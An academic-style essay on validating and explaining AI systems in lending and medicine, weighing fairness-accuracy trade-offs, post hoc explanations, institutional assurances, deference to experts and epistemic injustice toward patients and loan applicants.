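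In a holistic validation, the bank would also ask why making the model fairer makes it less accurate. Perhaps its records show that carers changed jobs but not why, and adding the reason would make the model both fairer and more accurate. Better data narrowed the gap in face recognition, but it will not always remove the conflict between fairness and accuracy. If the bank has improved its records as far as it can and still has to choose between 88% and 86%, the figures that Kearns and Roth ask for will help it more than a general instruction to consider values. Their method therefore looks like a useful part of a holistic validation, but not the whole of it. Grote and Buchholz see a similar mixture of ethics and epistemology in the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

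### Every stage, or only some

The last step is the most ambitious, and Russo and her co-authors word it in two ways. In their later abstract, they want values incorporated at "critical stages" of the process, but also considered "at each stage". The argument more easily supports the weaker wording, "critical stages", because some stages may involve no value choice worth discussing, such as when a programmer rewrites code to make it run faster.

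But it is hard to know in advance which stages are critical. Suppose a programmer has to decide what the scorecard should do when an applicant's employment field is blank, and enters zero years. This seemingly minor choice takes two points per year of employment from everyone with incomplete records, who may have little in common except irregular work. A brief check at every stage, with a fuller one wherever it finds a choice like this, would probably meet the argument's requirement with a reasonable amount of work.

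A critic might prefer to audit the finished system, when its effects are visible. In April, Russo and her co-authors described their approach as complementing accounts of this kind, which "target post-hoc ethical assessment". That seems sensible, as each kind of check can find things the other would miss. An audit can reveal harms that nobody foresaw, such as loan officers overruling the score only for customers they know. But it cannot produce repayment records for people the bank never lent to. The bank could have arranged to collect some at the design stage, for instance by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold and accepting the extra defaults.

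Niedda and Russo extend the approach by treating care as an epistemic concept as well as an ethical one. The blank employment field illustrates this, though the example isn't theirs. A programmer who enters zero without finding out whose records are blank, or why, is careless with both the evidence and the applicants, and investigating the blanks would correct both faults.

### Whether explaining outputs helps

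Post hoc explanations, the main product of XAI research, do not appear in any of the four steps. Robbins doubts that they have any ethical use, though he considers only methods that explain a single output of a finished model. He argues that machine learning is valuable because it finds patterns that people cannot put into words, so an explanation in words must be a translation, which we cannot judge without knowing the original language. He also cites an experiment in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning had to make classifications. Those who received explanations from SHAP, a popular method for calculating feature weights, found them confusing and did no better than those who received none.

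Robbins accepts that explanations can be useful for research. If an explanation indicated that an accurate skin cancer model relied on an unexpected feature of moles, scientists could test whether that feature matters, and the explanation would have helped even if it described the model badly. He thinks ethics is different because we need to evaluate the considerations behind a decision, and an explanation that may misrepresent them only adds a second opaque process.

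Robbins's comparison with translation is less damaging than it looks. Someone who knows no German could test a phrasebook by trying its phrases on Germans and watching their reactions. Engineers can likewise change an input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies, which is what Boge and Mosig ask for. Passing such tests would give some reason to rely on the explanation, though it would not prove that the explanation matches the model's inner workings. Robbins also sets aside models simple enough to follow and explanations of a model as a whole, so his argument gives the bank no reason to keep secret its scorecard or the multiple behind its threshold. If anything, his view that we should evaluate the considerations themselves fits well with the glass box.

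Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend XAI against seven criticisms. They concede that explanations can be wrong, that users are prone to confirmation bias and that there is no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is. They recommend simple models wherever possible. But they do not think misuse is a reason to abandon XAI. They compare it with p-values, which researchers often misunderstand, and argue that such misunderstanding is not a good reason to abandon significance tests. Some statisticians do want to abandon those tests, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

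Their reply to Robbins's kind of worry depends on the kind of data. If an explanation highlights a kidney on a scan, a doctor can't tell whether the network has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. In a health record, each entry has a clear meaning, so a doctor who reads that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can compare this with what else she knows about the patient and decide whether the prediction is sensible. Clear entries make the explanation easier to understand, though not necessarily more accurate.

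Cinà and colleagues then consider an objection similar to computational reliabilism. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they do, so the objection is that AI should not have to meet a higher standard. Cinà and colleagues answer that a hospital can demand both a trial and an explanation. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the operator needs to control. AI models can also fail after a successful trial. They may rely on spurious correlations or become unreliable when the incoming data change, and trials themselves often use unrepresentative patients or go out of date. Explanations could help developers reject implausible models before a trial and help doctors notice problems afterwards. Cinà and colleagues conclude that XAI is a useful tool against loss of control,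 which clinical validation alone cannot prevent.

They are right that trials leave a gap, but they present no experiment in which doctors with explanations catch more failures than doctors without them. The radiographer is also an awkward example, because her training teaches her how the machine works and how it goes wrong, and she doesn't receive a separate explanation of every image. That supports teaching doctors about a model's data, limits and typical errors, which is closer to Russo and her co-authors' proposal than to a list of feature weights for each patient.

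The dispute continues. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) offers a qualified argument for explanations in high-risk settings, meant to work even on the terms of those who deny that explanations are required. Other defenders have focused on the decisions and the people who receive them, but Buijsman starts from the needs of the people who make them, such as the loan officer at the bank who has to decide whether to overrule a score of 57.

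## What an explanation must do for the people affected

A loan officer may be able to overrule a score of 57 for a good reason, but the applicant can only ask about the score and judge the answer without being able to check most of it. This is an epistemic asymmetry, in which one party to an exchange has expertise that the other lacks. Babushkina reads the framework of Russo and her co-authors as an attempt to reduce such asymmetries by involving non-experts in assessing AI systems. Russo and her co-authors take their tool for this from argumentation theory, Wagemans's field.

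### Testing an expert's word

If a radiologist tells the woman with the mammogram that the network's reading of her image is reliable, and the woman believes it on the radiologist's word, she is relying on an argument from expert opinion. Its premises are that the radiologist is an expert on the matter and that she asserts the claim, and its conclusion is that the claim is acceptable. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* compares Wagemans's version of this argument with others and finds that they all assume an expert's judgement is defeasible evidence, meaning evidence that further information can outweigh.

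Critical questions are a way of looking for that further information. The woman could ask whether the radiologist is an expert on this matter, whether the claim is true, whether other experts agree and whether other interests are at play. A radiologist knows a great deal about breast tissue but perhaps little about neural networks, so even the question about expertise isn't simple. The woman needs the radiologist because she can't establish for herself whether the claim is true, so in practice she has to ask what evidence there is for it.

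She can get a second opinion to find out whether other experts agree. But Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree. Watson is replying to Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, who hold that people have expert authority only if non-experts regard them as experts. If Watson is right, the woman can learn that experts disagree but not which of them to believe. Knowing that they disagree would still be useful before she agrees to a treatment.

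Outsiders can often investigate interests more easily. For example, the hospital may have paid a lot for the network, or the network's developer may fund the radiologist's research. Interests are especially relevant in finance. Bednarz and Przhedetsky argue in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* that financial firms that automate their decisions benefit from a culture of secrecy, which helps them avoid scrutiny and liability. A bank that refuses to explain a score may want to stop people from gaming its model, but it may also want to avoid complaints.

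### Four exchanges

In the slides for a talk on their article, Russo and her co-authors present four exchanges about AI systems. In each, someone asks an epistemic question and an ethical one. The exchanges differ in who asks, who answers and what kind of answer they give.

In one kind of exchange, an expert questions another expert, who answers in technical detail. For example, a radiologist might ask the network's developer how accurate it is and whether it works equally well for women of different ethnic backgrounds. The developer could describe the test images and give her the error rates for each group. She can then check whether any group was too small to support the figures, and run the network on her own hospital's images to compare the results.

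Technical detail can still mislead experts in other fields. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning 2022) discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they largely ignored the model. Yet its predictions were accurate, because patients with asthma received more immediate and intensive care. A list of the most predictive features would not have helped, since it would only have named asthma. The doctors needed to know that the predictions were based on the usual care for each kind of patient, not equal care for everyone.

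The second exchange is between an expert and a patient. The expert again answers in technical detail, which means nothing to the patient. If the developer gave the woman with the mammogram the same error rates, they would still be true, but she could do little with them except show them to someone who understands them.

In the third exchange, the expert answers a patient by pointing to standards, codes or certifying bodies instead of technical detail. Russo and her co-authors call this "institutionalization", and the answer it produces is an institutional assurance. The radiologist might say that a regulator has approved the network and that its developers follow a code of ethics. The woman can check without any mathematics whether the approval exists, what it requires and whether it covers this hospital's use of the network, but she cannot check whether the network read her image correctly.

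In the last exchange, a bank employee answers a loan applicant by saying that the bank belongs to an ethical banking federation. The applicant can confirm the membership and read the conditions for joining. But the employee is not an expert and doesn't claim to know anything about the model, so any authority has to come from the federation. Membership answers the applicant's ethical question better than her epistemic one, because it is some evidence that the bank treats customers decently but hardly any evidence that people with 57 points tend not to repay.

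The fault may also lie outside the bank. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, a third party such as a credit bureau typically first checks an applicant's income, debts and credit history. The bank then feeds the resulting score into its own "traffic light" model of default risk. If the bureau has wrongly recorded a missed payment, even an ethical bank may refuse the applicant.

### How much the authors claim

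Russo and colleagues write from the designers' point of view and want "every salient actor involved" to be able to inspect values. This demand applies to the process and does not require that everyone affected receive an explanation they understand. Neither the April abstract nor the published one mentions a right to contest a decision.

Much depends on who counts as a salient actor. Including the applicant fits the rest of the abstract better. A bank could argue that the actors are only those who build, buy and operate the model, and that the applicant is merely subject to it. But that would leave out most of the non-experts with a reason to ask questions, which would defeat the purpose of moving beyond expert assessment.

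The references to vulnerable groups leave a similar gap. In both abstracts, Russo and colleagues treat vulnerability as something for designers to consider. A bank could thoroughly study its error rates for migrant women without any migrant woman seeing the results. To meet the demand for inspection as well, the bank would have to let these women ask questions. A bank that has overlooked them in its statistics will probably also overlook them when deciding who may ask.

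### Trust without grounds to contest

Suppose the applicant's missed payment is a clerical error, and she would get the loan without it. The employee tells her, truthfully, that the bank belongs to the federation. She now trusts the bank more, but she doesn't know that the missed payment counted against her, so she cannot dispute it. A counterfactual explanation could have told her this. The assurance may even have harmed her by making further questions seem unnecessary.

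This is the main objection to institutional assurance. The best reply is that the assurance is itself an argument, which the applicant can test. She can ask whether the federation knows about credit models or only about ethical investment. She can also ask whether it has inspected this bank's model, whether a consumer organisation agrees with its judgement, and whether it depends on fees from the banks it vouches for. If the federation has no good answers, she has reason to discount its endorsement.

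The reply successfully defends inclusive assessment, because the applicant can ask all this without understanding the model. But it assumes that someone will answer her. The federation may refer her to an auditor, who refers her to a professional body, and eventually she will have to trust somebody. Theunissen and Browning cite Helen Nissenbaum's observation that patients accept a surgical consent form because they already trust medicine, with its long training, certification, peer oversight and professional codes. The form would not create that trust if patients lacked it.

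Good answers about the federation would not reveal the clerical error either. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know what data the bank used about her and how they affected the result. She also needs access to someone with the power to correct a mistake. Critical questions can help her ask for these things but do not give her a right to them.

Theunissen and Browning propose institutional explanations that would give people more than an assurance. They want the institutions behind a medical system to disclose the values built into it, the metrics they used to judge its accuracy, how they will audit it over time, and how medical professionals helped to shape it. One of their examples is a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred images. Nurses could not have learned from that score alone that the system often failed on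 the poorer images they had to work with.

Audits matter because a sound assurance can go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives when doctors knew so little. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, and Theunissen and Browning think hospitals should no longer have relied on the algorithm without independent testing.

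They also tell the story of a friend of one of them, whose chemotherapy had ended with the removal of her cancer. A system predicted that another round would make recurrence much less likely, and the staff pressed her to have it. The staff could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable on, what factors it used or when anyone had last evaluated it. She was weighing the prediction against how miserable the treatment was. This is one second-hand anecdote, but it illustrates how little staff can offer a patient when they have only been told to trust a system.

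Theunissen and Browning intend institutional explanations for medical professionals, who are then supposed to inform their patients. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* uses a standard distinction between decision-makers and decision-recipients. In these terms, an institutional explanation goes to the decision-maker, and the recipient learns only what the decision-maker passes on. Russo and her co-authors are more demanding in this respect, since they want non-experts to be able to conduct the inquiry themselves.

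### Deferring to experts

One could object that they demand too much. People evacuate their homes when meteorologists warn of a hurricane, although few could follow the reasoning behind the forecast. Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that such deference is reasonable and ethically responsible. A patient would need something close to a medical education to follow her doctor's reasoning fully, and we don't expect her to get one. Ross suggests that people may sometimes defer to opaque AI in a similar way, provided they can establish by other means that it is trustworthy. On this view, transparency is mainly a way to ensure that trust is well placed, and insisting on it could keep AI out of fields such as health, where it might do the most good.

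The argument lends some support to the third exchange, because standards and codes help make it reasonable to defer to doctors. It is less convincing for the bank, because the bank and the applicant disagree about which errors matter more. In weather forecasting, by contrast, the meteorologist and the homeowner both want the forecast to be right, and neither gains from a needless evacuation. Ross accepts that it may be wrong to use opaque AI in hiring, where hidden bias could harm applicants, and lending looks more like hiring than like weather forecasting.

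It also matters whom one would be deferring to. *Experts or Authorities?* argues that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the kind of understanding and the intellectual abilities that expertise requires. This is plausible for an image classifier and obvious for a scorecard, whether or not it is true of the most capable systems. The paper allows that a person who uses an AI system successfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this agent can be an expert. If so, the woman with the mammogram should ask whether the radiologist knows when to distrust the network. A bank employee who merely reads a score from a screen would not pass this test.

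### What the patient knows

Pozzi and Durán are concerned with information that needs to move from the person affected to the expert, the reverse of the direction discussed so far. They share the goal of Russo and her co-authors but prefer to work from a concrete case, and they put more weight on the idea that epistemology is itself normative, because it concerns what people should believe. They say Russo and her co-authors seem not to embrace this idea when they class explainability as epistemic and fairness as normative.

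In Pozzi and Durán's case, a system correctly diagnoses a patient's melanoma, recommends chemotherapy and gives a good explanation. Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which may call for a blood transfusion, and the patient's values rule out transfusions. Pozzi and Durán stipulate that the doctor is in no position to dispute or ignore the output. They argue that she may still believe chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically, but not that it is the best treatment for this patient. The system should take the refusal into account and produce a new recommendation, such as surgery. If it cannot, the patient will refuse, receive the same recommendation and have to refuse again.

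They describe this as an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. For example, a doctor commits one if prejudice about ill people leads her to disbelieve a patient's account of pain. Pozzi and Durán focus on epistemic objectification, which means treating someone as a mere source of information, like a blood sample, rather than as an informant who can tell others what she knows. Fricker attributes this to prejudice, but nobody in the melanoma case is prejudiced and a machine cannot be, so Pozzi and Durán extend the concept. The system can use the patient's test results but cannot take in what she says, and they think this is enough to objectify her.

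The case depends heavily on the stipulation about the doctor, because most doctors would ask about transfusions and change the plan. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, address the less extreme situation in which a clinician has a different course of action in mind from the one the system recommends. But the stipulation has some basis in practice. Pozzi and Durán point to the American opioid risk scores, which have led doctors to abandon patients and deny them medication.

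The patient could receive a correct explanation from a fully certified hospital and still have no acceptable treatment. This is true even if, as one could also object, her values do not affect any belief about the melanoma and only change the question from what would treat it best to what would be best for her. Critical questions would help her only in part. If she asked whether the recommendation allows for her refusal of transfusions, the hospital would learn something it needs to know, but someone must be able to act on it. The designers could make that possible, for instance by letting staff enter treatments that a patient has ruled out. This fits the vantage point that Russo and her co-authors chose.

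### What different groups need

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) advise designers to ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it. The paper divides the people who need explanations into four groups. Developers want to find and fix faults, operators such as doctors and bankers want to use the outputs in their decisions, and validators such as auditors want to assess fairness and compliance. Subjects, such as patients and customers, usually have little technical or specialist knowledge and want to understand a decision, contest it or decide whether to trust it.

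Dhar and colleagues say that explanations for subjects must be accessible enough to "empower recourse", a requirement that goes beyond the two abstracts by Russo and her co-authors. They recommend counterfactuals for this group, but not feature-weight methods, which they consider better suited to developers and validators. They also count advocacy groups as validators. If they are right, a consumer organisation acting for the loan applicant needs the detailed explanation an auditor would get, while the applicant needs a simpler one she can act on. They based this design framework on earlier literature and did not test it on users.

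*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of what people say they need. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the researchers questioned 400 people about generative AI: 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, centred on accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of end-users said that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

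Respondents also rated the importance of 13 features, including plain-language explanations, source citations, independent audits and ways to seek recourse, and said whether an AI tool they used had each one. Smith and colleagues calculated a gap for each feature by converting its importance rating to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracting the percentage of people who said it was available. The gaps were substantially larger for end-users than for builders, which suggests that existing forms of transparency serve builders better.

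The survey is consistent with the claim that an explanation that satisfies an expert may not satisfy anyone else, but it is only indirect evidence about patients and loan applicants. Smith and colleagues recruited most end-users and builders through an online research platform and most policymakers through personal contacts, so the groups may not be representative. The end-users also chose to use a chatbot or similar tool, whereas a loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's model. People who don't know whether they can appeal are hardly better off than those who know they can't, but the availability figures leave out everyone who answered "unsure".
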